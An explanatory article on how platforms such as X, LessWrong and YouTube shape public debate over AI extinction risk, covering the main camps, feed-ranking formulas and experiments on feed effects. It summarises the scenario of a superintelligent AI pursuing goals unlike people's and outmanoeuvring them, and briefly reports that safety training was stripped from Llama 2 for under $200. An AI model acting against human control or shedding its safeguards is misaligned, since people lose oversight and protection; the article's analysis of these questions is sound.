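# How social media shapes public debate about AI existential risk

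## What is the debate about AI and human extinction, and where online does it take place?

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Researchers, company executives, philosophers and campaigners disagree about how likely this is, how it would happen and what to do about it. They have argued about much of this online, first on specialist blogs and forums and later on the big social media platforms, where people with no technical background now come across the debate too.

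### The claim in plain words

Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* describes the better-known versions of the claim. In some, people do most of the harm. A state or terrorist group uses AI to design an unstoppable disease, or AI systems draw countries into a nuclear war. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, concluded that safeguards in command systems currently prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, but that this could change if AI models became part of the decision-making chain.

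The risk specific to AI requires no human attacker. It comes from superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Developers do not know how to specify human purposes precisely enough to build them into such a system. If its goal differs from what people want and people stand in the way, a system able to outmanoeuvre them has a reason to do so, even without malice. In a 2003 example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine given the task of making as many paper clips as possible ends up turning the whole Earth into paper clip factories.

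The argument that AI could cause human extinction is about future systems. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning of extinction, told CNN that current models are "not intelligent enough to outsmart us", according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Proponents have more trouble explaining how a machine that outthinks people would lead to extinction. Coxon wrote on X that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, told Gulf News that the arguments are "sci-fi". A common reply is that a beginner playing a chess grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win. That seems a fair answer to people who ask for a detailed scenario, but it assumes an enormous gap in ability that many sceptics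 doubt will ever exist.

### Who holds what

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, wants people to stop trying to build superintelligence. Aaron Scher of MIRI said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that if humanity builds it with present methods and understanding, "it would go catastrophically wrong". MIRI has proposed an international agreement under which governments would gather AI chips into declared facilities, monitor their use and restrict some research. Others who share the worry would accept slower development, or a pause while safety research catches up.

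The heads of the leading AI companies think the risk is real but build the technology anyway. Many people in the debate state their view as a P(doom), a personal probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, though they don't agree on how to define the outcome or the period. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have given figures of about 10 to 25% in interviews, and that all three are continuing their work. The usual justification, as Coxon described it at Anthropic, is that nobody else will act responsibly, so the careful company must build the technology first. People who want a halt find this intolerable. In late 2026 the president of MIRI, the head of the Center for AI Safety and other campaigners signed a "MisAnthropic Statement" accusing Anthropic of exploiting its reputation for safety. The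 Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, an opinion piece hostile to both sides, describes the dispute as a split among "doomers", a mostly unfriendly word for people who consider AI extinction a serious possibility.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that formed on Twitter and wants AI developed as fast as possible. Prakash Narayanan, who once had e/acc in his X profile but later decided the movement was not for him, defends a related optimism in an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira. According to Shapira, in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Narayanan expects AI to start improving itself within a year, yet gives doom by 2050 a probability of "literally zero". Narayanan argues that a market with many competitors, in which somebody has to pay for every data centre, will prevent any one AI system from taking control of the future. He also allows a 5% chance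 that silicon bodies will have replaced all human bodies by 2050, which many people would count as doom. People's estimates of the probability of doom, or P(doom), can therefore differ because they expect different futures or only because they define doom differently.

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is probably the best-known person who thinks the extinction scenario is unfounded. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) sets out the reasoning he gave on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview series that often features scientists and technologists. LeCun expects AI capability to grow gradually, which leaves time to fix problems. He also expects new techniques to spread through the industry too quickly for any single actor to keep a decisive lead. If a hostile AI tries to manipulate people, he expects each person's own AI assistant to block the attempt,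 much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, calls the warnings nonsense, as reported in Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026).

Many researchers in AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as discrimination, hold that talk of extinction, however likely extinction is, draws regulators, money and journalists away from those harms. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, treats the extinction story as one that the AI industry itself has imposed. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the objection into three claims about how talk of extinction distracts from real harm: it inflates hype and investment, it hands policy discussions to technology executives who favour regulating themselves, and it lets companies steer the public towards future risks. The paper disputes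 these claims. On the second, it replies that executives owe their prominence to power and money they already had, and that a wider range of risks strengthens the case for regulating now. This weakens the causal claim but doesn't refute it, since an executive who was already powerful can still use the subject to his advantage.

### Why the positions do not lie on one line

These people don't fit neatly on a scale from fear to enthusiasm. Narayanan agrees with the most worried people about how fast AI is advancing but disagrees with them completely about where it leads. LeCun dismisses an AI takeover, yet he told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger". Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose two writers disclaim any expertise in AI, gives little credence to the idea of machines acting on their own motives but takes seriously what governments and criminals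 could do with those machines.

In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) examine the version of the two-camp picture that sets AI ethics against AI safety, the research community associated with catastrophic risks. They argue that the two communities fundamentally disagree about how likely uncontrollable AI is, but that both want regulation and doubt that companies take responsibility seriously. People combine answers freely on many related questions, such as whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether openly released models are dangerous, and whether the concentration of power in AI companies is undemocratic. Bristow and colleagues also assert that traditional and social media overstate the conflict. This is plausible, but they present no measurements to support it.

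To measure what the disagreement consists of, Koçak and colleagues had several language models extract each guest's conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, from episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to March 2026. Two human coders checked the extracted arguments for thirty speakers. On existential risk, the models found 106 pessimistic conclusions, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The models then compared each pessimistic conclusion with each optimistic one from a different speaker and classified 82% of these pairs as flatly contradictory, against 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on human relationships.

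The models also traced each contradiction to the premises on which the speakers first disagreed. About 40% of those premises were beliefs about cause and effect, 26% were forecasts, 19% were beliefs about current facts, and only 11% were values. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree on what AI can do today. They disagree about whether capability will grow slowly enough for safeguards to keep pace and whether there would be a second chance after a serious failure. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, also found that respondents clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent.

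The podcast study deals directly with AI risk, unlike much of the research on online argument. But its speakers are guests who have hours to explain themselves, and people who exchange short posts may well argue about different things.

### The places where people argue

LessWrong is a forum for long essays and comment threads. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is among the most pessimistic people in the debate, with a P(doom) close to 100%. The site is the centre of the rationalist community, whose members try to reason better by using probability theory and research on cognitive bias. AI catastrophe is a leading concern for them. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. AI risk competes for attention there with global health and animal welfare.

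X, formerly Twitter, is built for short public posts that anyone can repost or quote with a comment. Executives, researchers and their critics answer one another most visibly there, and slower kinds of writing draw on their posts. Two of the diagrams of opinion that Bristow and colleagues reproduce began as posts on X. Bluesky has a similar format and lets users choose among feeds designed by other users. Some of its members left X after Musk bought it in 2022. Reddit is divided into thousands of separate boards, each with its own subject and volunteer moderators, so r/ControlProblem can discuss how to prevent an AI catastrophe while many members of r/singularity look forward to superintelligence.

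Substack is a newsletter publishing service with comments and optional paid subscriptions. Arguments that start elsewhere often move there when the participants need more space. In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, annoyed by the psychologist Steven Pinker's social media posts on AI, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in an open letter on Substack, saying that live debates are confrontational. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed about live debates but called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable".

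YouTube suits length as well, and the Narayanan debate runs for about two hours. TikTok and Instagram are mainly places for short clips and pictures, and creators commonly cut one recording to fit all three. Shapira, in *Sophie & Jess from Artificial Insanity*, interviews two Hollywood producers who lost their jobs early in the AI boom and now make a podcast about AI, with about 30,000 followers across their accounts. The two successes he links to are a clip with a million views on ChatGPT's odd obsession with goblins and a reel with two million on a protest at an animation festival. Neither is about extinction, although the subject takes up much of the interview. Their followers may well have come for the goblins. (A view is a platform's count of times a post was displayed or played, not of people who read or watched it.)

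### From specialist blogs to mass attention

The online argument took shape in the 2000s. Yudkowsky wrote on the blog Overcoming Bias, which started in 2006, and founded LessWrong in 2009. For the next decade, the people who discussed extinction at length were mostly members of these communities and a few academics.

One sample of tweets gives an idea of the wider conversation in that period. For *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020) collected 300 tweets over three weeks in April and May 2019 by searching for "AI" and "artificial intelligence". Of the 172 that were about artificial intelligence, eight concerned existential risk, seven oppression and discrimination, and six economic inequality. One author coded the tweets by hand, and a second checked a random sample of the codes.

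Eight out of 172 tweets is just under 5%. Even if the tweets were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 2% to 9%, and the sample is too small to show whether extinction was a more or less common subject than discrimination. The reported totals are also slightly inconsistent. Krafft and colleagues say that 15% of the relevant tweets touched on at least one of the three issues, but 21 tweets are at most 12% of 172. The sample is adequate for their purpose, which was only to confirm that the public raised these issues. As a baseline, it shows little more than that people on Twitter were already discussing extinction in 2019 and that it was a small part of what they wrote about AI.

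OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and two public appeals followed the next spring. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it. Researchers who study AI's present harms criticized the letter angrily because they thought it gave speculative dangers too much weight and ignored damage the industry was already doing.

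On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Unlike the pause letter, which called on laboratories to stop some of their work, the statement contained no policy demands, so people building the technology could sign it without changing course. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this".

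From 2025, video creators took the subject to audiences beyond the forums and the technology press. Then, in September 2026, Coxon announced his resignation in a thread on X that drew tens of millions of views. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, was already calling it viral on 10 September. The view count cannot be compared with the 2019 sample to show a trend, because it measures how often one thread was displayed, while the 2019 figure is a share of posts. Still, general news outlets were by then explaining the dispute to readers who had never followed it. On 15 September, Euronews published a guide to its leading figures under a headline that divided them into doomers and boosters. Amodei does not fit obviously into either group, since he warns that AI could wipe out humanity and runs a company that builds it.

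## How do platforms decide which posts about AI risk people see?

People usually open LessWrong looking for an essay, but users of X, YouTube or TikTok may come across the same argument about extinction without looking for it, because software predicted that they would react to the post. This method, called engagement ranking, orders a feed by the predicted chance that a user will like, reply to, share or keep watching each item.

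X is the easiest platform to examine because it has published parts of its ranking code several times since 2023. Researchers have also run some of the best ranking experiments on X. Those experiments are about party politics, so applying them to AI risk involves some guesswork.

### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

JOPR's blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author traced X's latest code with the help of AI, describes what happens when someone opens the "For You" feed. The software first collects a few thousand candidate posts. One component supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another searches the rest of the platform for posts likely to interest the user, based on their history, including what they reacted to recently. Someone who spent last night replying to posts about AI doom will probably have more of them among their candidates this morning.

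A ranking model then makes about sixty predictions about how the user will respond to each candidate post, including how likely they are to like it, reply, repost it, copy its link, follow the author, mute the author or report the post, and how many seconds they will spend looking at it. The post's accuracy and its author's knowledge of AI matter only if they change what the user does.

The software multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

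score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

Likes, replies and shares have positive weights in a post's score, while mutes, blocks and reports have negative ones. The software then reduces the scores of repeat posts by the same author, so that one prolific account cannot fill the feed. The second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third about 44%, down to a minimum of 25% for later posts. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. A researcher's correction of a claim about AI is therefore at a disadvantage if it is posted as a reply rather than as a new post. The software can also lift one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in the feed.

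The top fifty posts go to a separate filter, which removes or hides behind a warning any that break X's visibility rules. The filter applies 26 more checks to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow than to posts from accounts they do. The user then sees up to 35 posts.

### A worked example

Twitter first published its weights in March 2023, a few months before it became X. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a web page that reproduces the formula, lists 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists −74 for negative feedback, such as telling the platform that a post is unwelcome, and −369 for a report. A reply therefore had 27 times the weight of a like. (Another figure is also in circulation. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from a research centre at New York University,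 repeats an early reading in which a reply is worth 27 retweets. That would double its weight, since a retweet counted for two likes.)

For example, one post about AI extinction might calmly summarize a survey of experts, while another calls everyone who works at an AI company an accomplice to murder. The model might predict that a certain user has a 4% chance of liking the calm post and a 0.2% chance of replying to it, but a 2% chance of liking the provocative post and a 1% chance of replying to it.

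| | Calm post | Provocative post |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.020 | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010 |
| Reply | 0.002 × 13.5 = 0.027 | 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.135 |
| Score | 0.047 | 0.145 |

The provocative post scores three times as high, although the user is only half as likely to like it. But provocative posts also annoy people. If the model predicts a 0.1% chance of negative feedback, the score drops by 0.074, to 0.071. At a chance of about 0.13%, the two posts would score the same. Under the 2023 weights, a provocative post scored higher only if the people it irritated argued with the author and very few of them complained to the platform.

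These weights apply to one user's predicted behaviour, not to a running count, so a real reply did not add 13.5 points to a post. JOPR rebuts a similar mistake about the newer code, the claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which came from dividing one weight by another.

### What X has changed and disclosed

The 2023 weights are out of date. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* warned at the time that platforms adjust such weights frequently. CSMaP also pointed out that the release lacked key parameters, the trained model and the data.

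On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish the code of a new algorithm within seven days and to repeat this every four weeks. X's engineers released the code on 20 January, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The new ranking model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model made by Musk's company xAI. Musk called the release a victory for transparency, but researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) said it would not help anyone trying to understand how X works now.

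X has disclosed more since then. An update dated 15 May (X, 2026) added a version of the system that outsiders can run from end to end. A release in August made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, as Slashdot reported, and X began offering some users a page showing whether its ranking systems had affected their posts. These disclosures answer part of the researchers' complaint, but they still don't show what hundreds of millions of actual feeds contain.

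In the August code, a like still has a weight of 0.5, but a reply has only 5. Copying a post's link has a weight of 20, and a report has −234. Social Media Today gives the same figures for likes, replies and copied links, citing a Business Insider reporter's separate reading of the code. With the new weights for likes and replies, the calm post in the example scores 0.030 and the provocative one 0.060, so the provocative post now scores twice as high instead of three times as high. A predicted 0.013% chance of a report would now erase that lead, compared with 0.027% in 2023.

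But the August code has an exception that could matter a good deal in a small field like AI safety. When two users follow each other, the weight for a reply to an original post can rise from 5 to 20. The provocative post then scores 0.21 and the calm one 0.06. If the predicted reactions stay the same, provocative posts do best among people who already follow one another, as many AI researchers and campaigners do. The example leaves out more than fifty other predictions, so it can show how a weight changes the order of two posts but not which posts X actually shows people.

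### Does ranking make feeds angrier?

Finding out how platforms decide which posts people see requires comparing a ranked feed with an unranked one. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the two for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's ranking put first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in a random order.

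The ranked tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary), and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. In an earlier essay version of the study, 62% of the political tweets in the ranked feed expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Ranking increased both, but anger was already common in the chronological feed, where the tweets came from accounts that users had chosen to follow.

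Ranking also favours posts that are already popular. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that ranking reduced the exposure of tweets with no likes by 88%, though low exposure could itself be why some of those tweets had no likes. *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) later found that the median post had 933 likes in the ranked feed and 40 in the chronological feed.

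In the same comparison, posts from news organizations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed, and posts from political activists appeared 27% more often. If this holds for AI, people who use the ranked feed will hear about extinction more from campaigners and less from newspapers that set out both sides. This is an extrapolation, but a plausible one, because nothing in the pattern seems specific to elections.

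### What the feed does to opinions

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether changing people's feeds would change their feelings. They ran the study on X during the 2024 American election campaign, and *Science* published it in 2025. The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds as they loaded. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then spent a week either moving hostile partisan posts far down the feed or adding more of them. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

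Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with the control group, ratings ended 2.11 points higher among people shown fewer hostile posts and 2.48 points lower among those shown more. The researchers compare this with about three years of the long-term growth in hostility between American parties, which sounds larger than two points on a 100-point scale. Both estimates are rough, and the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06. While people were reading, anger and sadness rose with more hostile posts and fell with fewer, but the researchers found no difference in emotions after the week ended.

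In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks, without changing the ranking algorithm itself. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one shifted an index of views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither switch had a detectable effect on party loyalty or on hostility between parties.

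One explanation for the lopsided result is that people had started following accounts the algorithm showed them, particularly conservative activists, and kept following them after the ranking was turned off. This would also help explain why researchers found no effect on political attitudes when they replaced ranked feeds with chronological ones in a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram in 2020. However, the positive result depends entirely on people who had actively chosen the chronological feed. They made up only a quarter of the sample and may differ from everyone else in ways the researchers could not measure.

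The two experiments on X seem to have conflicting results on hostility, but they tested different changes. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine tenths of the hostile posts for one group, whereas switching between X's own feeds changes the mix of posts much less.

For AI risk, the shift in policy views is probably the more relevant result. Most people have identified with a political party for years, but few have held a settled opinion on superintelligence for that long. Opinions that are still forming should be easier to change, and the accounts people follow in their first weeks of interest in the topic may keep shaping what they read. Neither experiment asked about AI, so this is a guess.

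### Do people get what they choose?

A defender of engagement ranking can argue that the software only gives people more of what they respond to, and that users decide whom to follow and what to answer. Economists have long trusted what people do over what they say. Someone who tells a survey that they want sober analysis of AI, but spends the evening arguing with accelerationists, has arguably shown what they prefer. Research on YouTube also suggests caution about blaming algorithms for what people see. Many people once blamed YouTube's recommendations for leading viewers to extreme channels, but, as Milli and colleagues recount, later studies found that viewers often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites.

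Milli and colleagues tested this defence by asking users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, users slightly preferred the ranked tweets to the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations.

Replies may be part of the reason X's algorithm tends to favour posts that run slightly against users' values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the personal values of 715 American users of X with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values (a correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1), but the ones the algorithm favoured among these tended to run slightly against them (−0.15). People liked and reposted what they agreed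 with, but this pattern was much weaker for replies, and Democrats on average replied to posts that ran against their values.

This suggests a loop in which a user replies to a post to object to it, the system counts the reply as interest, and the user sees more such posts. For example, a worried AI researcher who keeps replying to dismissive posts might be shown more of them. The evidence for the loop is thin, however. The data on individual behaviour contain 961 actions by 149 people, and only 6.8% of those actions (about 65) were replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test.

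The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues fits the loop badly. Hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, and removing them did not significantly change how much people liked, reposted or used X. If that is right, platforms could show fewer hostile posts without losing much engagement. Hostile posts may spread because political posts in general attract reactions.

Ranking posts by what people say they want also has a drawback. Milli and colleagues reordered the tweets they had collected according to what users said they wanted. Anger and hostility declined, but mostly because tweets from political opponents disappeared. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Applied to AI, such a feed might show people who fear extinction less mockery, but it might also hide most of the sceptics' posts from them.

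### Ranking by watch time

People mostly watch on YouTube and TikTok, so the platforms learn more from viewing time than from replies. According to a 2021 press report that Milli and colleagues cite, TikTok's algorithm predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. YouTube has also long used expected watch time. Neither company has published the weights needed for a calculation like the one for X.

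Suppose YouTube estimates a 2% chance that a viewer will click on a two-hour debate about AI extinction, and expects them to watch for 20 minutes if they do. The debate's expected watch time is 24 seconds. A one-minute clip with a 30% chance of a click and 40 seconds of viewing has an expected watch time of 12 seconds. By this measure the debate ranks higher, although far fewer people would click on it. TikTok plays the next video without waiting for a click, which removes this advantage. A long argument there has to hold viewers through its first few seconds, like any other video.

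Disagreement also has a different effect when posts are ranked by watch time. An opponent who stops to argue can raise a post's predicted score on X, while one who swipes away on TikTok lowers the predicted viewing time. But people also keep watching things that frighten or appal them, and viewing time does not distinguish dread from interest. The Knight First Amendment Institute made this argument in 2023, when it praised Twitter for apparently not predicting whether users would pause on a tweet. By August 2026 X was making such predictions. Its code gives each predicted second of viewing a weight of 0.004, so 125 seconds count as much as a like predicted with certainty.

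The research on video is less alarming. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* tested more and less slanted recommendations on a YouTube-like system in three experiments on gun policy and the minimum wage, and found little effect on polarization. The exposures were short, though, and viewers may already have had opinions on these issues. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports that TikTok's recommendations did favour some partisan content over other content, but this doesn't show whether they changed anyone's mind.

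### Musk's two companies

Many of the people who argue about AI extinction do so on X, which ranks their posts with a model adapted from the work of the AI company xAI. Musk controls both companies and has a great deal of money at stake in the outcome of the debate, so he has a conflict of interest even if he never acts on it.

Elon Musk controls both X and xAI. It isn't obvious which posts about AI risk this conflict of interest would lead him to favor. A successful campaign to halt advanced AI would hurt xAI, but one that made people distrust Anthropic or OpenAI might help it. Musk also takes the risk of catastrophe seriously, so anyone trying to prove that X's feed was manipulated would first have to decide what manipulation would look like.

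Most evidence that X has favoured anyone concerns Musk's own posts or party politics. The code the company published in 2023 contained a label, "author_is_elon", that marked his tweets. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, says that earlier versions of the code directly revealed a preference for Musk's posts. The label alone would not prove this, since engineers can use a label to count how often an account appears as well as to promote it. A reader's comment under the 2023 blog post *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* points to a tweet in which Musk discussed having the label removed, and suggests that he had not known about it.

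Leibniz-HBI also argues that any bias is now in the trained model, where nobody can find it just by reading the code. That is a fair warning about the limits of published code, but it does not show that someone put a bias there. Gauthier and colleagues measured a political tilt. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, while liberal posts were about 3% more likely. But they also cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm favouring right-wing content well before Musk bought the company. A tilt like this can come from what users react to, without anyone intending it.

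To test whether X manipulates the AI debate, researchers would need to compare posts that criticize xAI with posts that criticize its rivals, choosing posts that users were about equally likely to engage with. If X consistently showed the posts criticizing xAI to fewer people, that would be evidence of manipulation in this debate, which the studies of party politics cannot provide.

None of the main studies described here reports results for posts about AI risk. Milli, Piccardi, Gauthier, Epstein and their colleagues sorted posts by emotion, politics or values. Their methods would work for AI, but the subject is rare enough that sample size is a problem. Milli and colleagues collected about 17,000 ranked tweets. If one in a thousand concerned extinction, there would be only 17, all from the month before the open letter calling for a pause. Gauthier and colleagues collected more than 268,000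 posts from each type of feed. At the same rate, nearly 270 from each would concern extinction, which might be enough for a rough comparison of what X showed people in the summer of 2023.

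## How do the rules and habits of online communities shape what is said?

People write differently for different audiences, and ranking software can only select from what they write. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe may write twenty pages of explanation on LessWrong but only one sentence on X, knowing that opponents may quote it. Communities also differ in what they reward and whom they ban, and this affects the arguments about extinction that people bother to make.

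### What LessWrong rewards

LessWrong's moderators check every new member's first contribution against the site's standards. After that, members vote one another's posts and comments up or down. The votes a member receives add up to a score called karma, and members with more karma cast stronger votes. If an established member's vote counts for five and a newcomer's for one, three established members who like a post outweigh fourteen newcomers who dislike it. Votes affect how visible a post is, so established members have the most say over what everyone else reads.

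Members expect writers to interpret their opponents charitably, admit uncertainty and say how likely things are. Writers will probably lose karma here for an insult that would do well on X, but they can gain it with a long post in which they define their terms and answer objections. Commenters often discuss the argument in similar detail.

Stating probabilities can reveal disagreements that words hide. Two people who both write that AI "could" kill everyone may seem to agree until one puts the chance at 2% and the other at 60%. Numbers also make it easier to notice when someone has changed their mind, though they can make a guess seem more precise than it is.

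Critics object that this system rewards insiders' assumptions. Members earn karma by writing things that earlier members like, and then use it to vote on what comes next. Writers who assume that a superintelligent system would pursue its goals at people's expense can go straight to the details, while those who doubt it have to argue from the beginning, in the insiders' vocabulary, before voters who may have settled the matter years ago. One post about extinction describes picking a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length in a formal language. If all we knew about the plan was that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, then according to the post, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. A biologist or a diplomat might have good reasons to doubt this but be unable to express them in a form that the site's voters would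 reward.

The membership probably makes this worse, because voting cannot correct a blind spot that most of the voters share. Among the 558 respondents to the site's 2023 survey, the median age was 29, 89% were male at birth, and more than half worked in computing. These figures are rough because the respondents volunteered.

The insiders may still be right. Members of a physics forum would also vote down newcomers who reject its basic assumptions, and they would usually be right. But physicists can point to experiments, while nobody has built a superintelligence on which to test the insiders' assumptions.

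### How LessWrong changed after ChatGPT

Researchers tested whether the site's members kept writing about the same things after chatbots became widely available, as they should have if the site only rewarded old assumptions. They collected posts with the tags "ai-risk" and "alignment" from 30 November 2021 to 30 November 2023, a year on either side of ChatGPT's release. They found 901 posts by 454 authors and analysed 884 of the posts.

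Close reading of a small sample of posts suggested two ways of writing about risk, which the researchers called "abstract" and "tangible". Abstract writing is about future superintelligence and has a philosophical style, and the paper clip machine is a typical example. Tangible writing is about what people could do with existing systems. In one such post, the writers reported using a single graphics processor and less than $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download.

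To sort the remaining posts, the researchers wrote 32 example sentences for each kind of risk. Software then compared each post's meaning with the two sets of examples and assigned the post to the closer set. Its choices matched the researchers' own judgement on 34 of 40 test posts, or 85%. With so few test posts, the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 71% to 93%. The human coders agreed with one another only 80% of the time, because many posts discuss both kinds of risk.

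The share of tangible posts rose from 28.5% in the year before ChatGPT to 39.5% in the year after, when about 60% of posts were still mainly about abstract risk. The share also rose after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, but by less, and this rise was no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted only the posts that the software classified most confidently.

Part of the rise may come from the method. One of the example sentences for tangible risk names ChatGPT, so posts written after its release could score as more tangible simply because they mention it. New members could also have caused the change without any older member shifting focus.

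The researchers concluded that LessWrong has one shared conversation about both kinds of risk, mainly because up to 94% of authors had written posts of both kinds. This figure can't be right as described, because more than 400 authors would each need to have written at least one tangible post, and the software classified fewer than 350 posts as tangible. Among only the clearest posts, the overlap was 2.3%, but this is also hard to interpret because most authors then have too few posts left to appear in both categories. The shift towards present-day systems is probably real, since the researchers found it with several measures, but it remains unclear whether the site has one conversation or two.

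### Short posts on X

Posts on X are short and easy to quote, so a critic's followers may first see a claim alongside the critic's mockery of it. This gives writers a reason to leave out conditions. "AI will kill us all" is easier to repeat than "There is perhaps a 20% chance of catastrophe if companies build superintelligence before anyone can control it". Sceptics are under the same pressure, since "doomers are a cult" is easier to share than an argument about how fast new techniques spread.

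Coxon wrote on X that specific scenarios were hard to convey. Coxon would have had more space to describe them on LessWrong, but a far smaller and more specialized audience.

Platforms also differ in what an angry reader can do. A LessWrong member who thinks a post is unfair can vote it down, while the obvious response on X is a reply or a hostile quotation. Both can bring the post more readers, since X's ranking favours replies. Writers therefore have less to gain from taking care over a post about AI risk on X than on LessWrong, although followers who know the subject may still value the care.

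### Comparing platforms with the help of AI

In 2025, two participants in a fellowship on using AI to support human reasoning looked for the actual groupings in the AI debate on X, where quarrels can make it look as if there are only two sides. One of them started with about 50 accounts that he considered good on AI and found more through the accounts they followed. He used an AI model to assess how much each account wrote about AI, based on up to 1,000 of its tweets. He left out organizations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers, then collected about 400,000 tweets, all from after 1 March 2023, from the 740 or so accounts most followed within this network.

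The model summarized each account's views, and he used the summaries to sort the accounts into five groups:

- people who expect powerful AI soon and think that good institutions and engineering can make it safe
- people who think that building superintelligence kills everyone by default
- people who want to scale up AI as fast as possible and fix safety problems along the way
- supporters of openly released models, who fear a few companies' control more than misuse
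- sceptics who think that current methods will not lead to human-level AI and that present harms deserve more attention

This supports the argument by Bristow and colleagues that views on AI are plural, but the map leaves out Musk and other people whose posts reach the widest public, because it limited how many followers an account could have. The debate may look most like a fight between two sides in those posts. The result also depends on the first 50 accounts, and sorting each account into one group hides people who belong in two.

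The same analyst chose a set of longer writings about where AI is heading and had a model extract the disagreements, which fell into five clusters: the speed and nature of progress, the main source of existential risk, the economic consequences, strategy between countries, and how hard it is to make AI pursue the goals people intend. The model also found recommendations that many of the writers shared, including technical safety research, protection against misuse, and national and international regulation. Writers with room to explain what they want done may find more to agree on than people exchanging short posts. But the analyst chose the texts by hand, so the selection could also explain the agreement.

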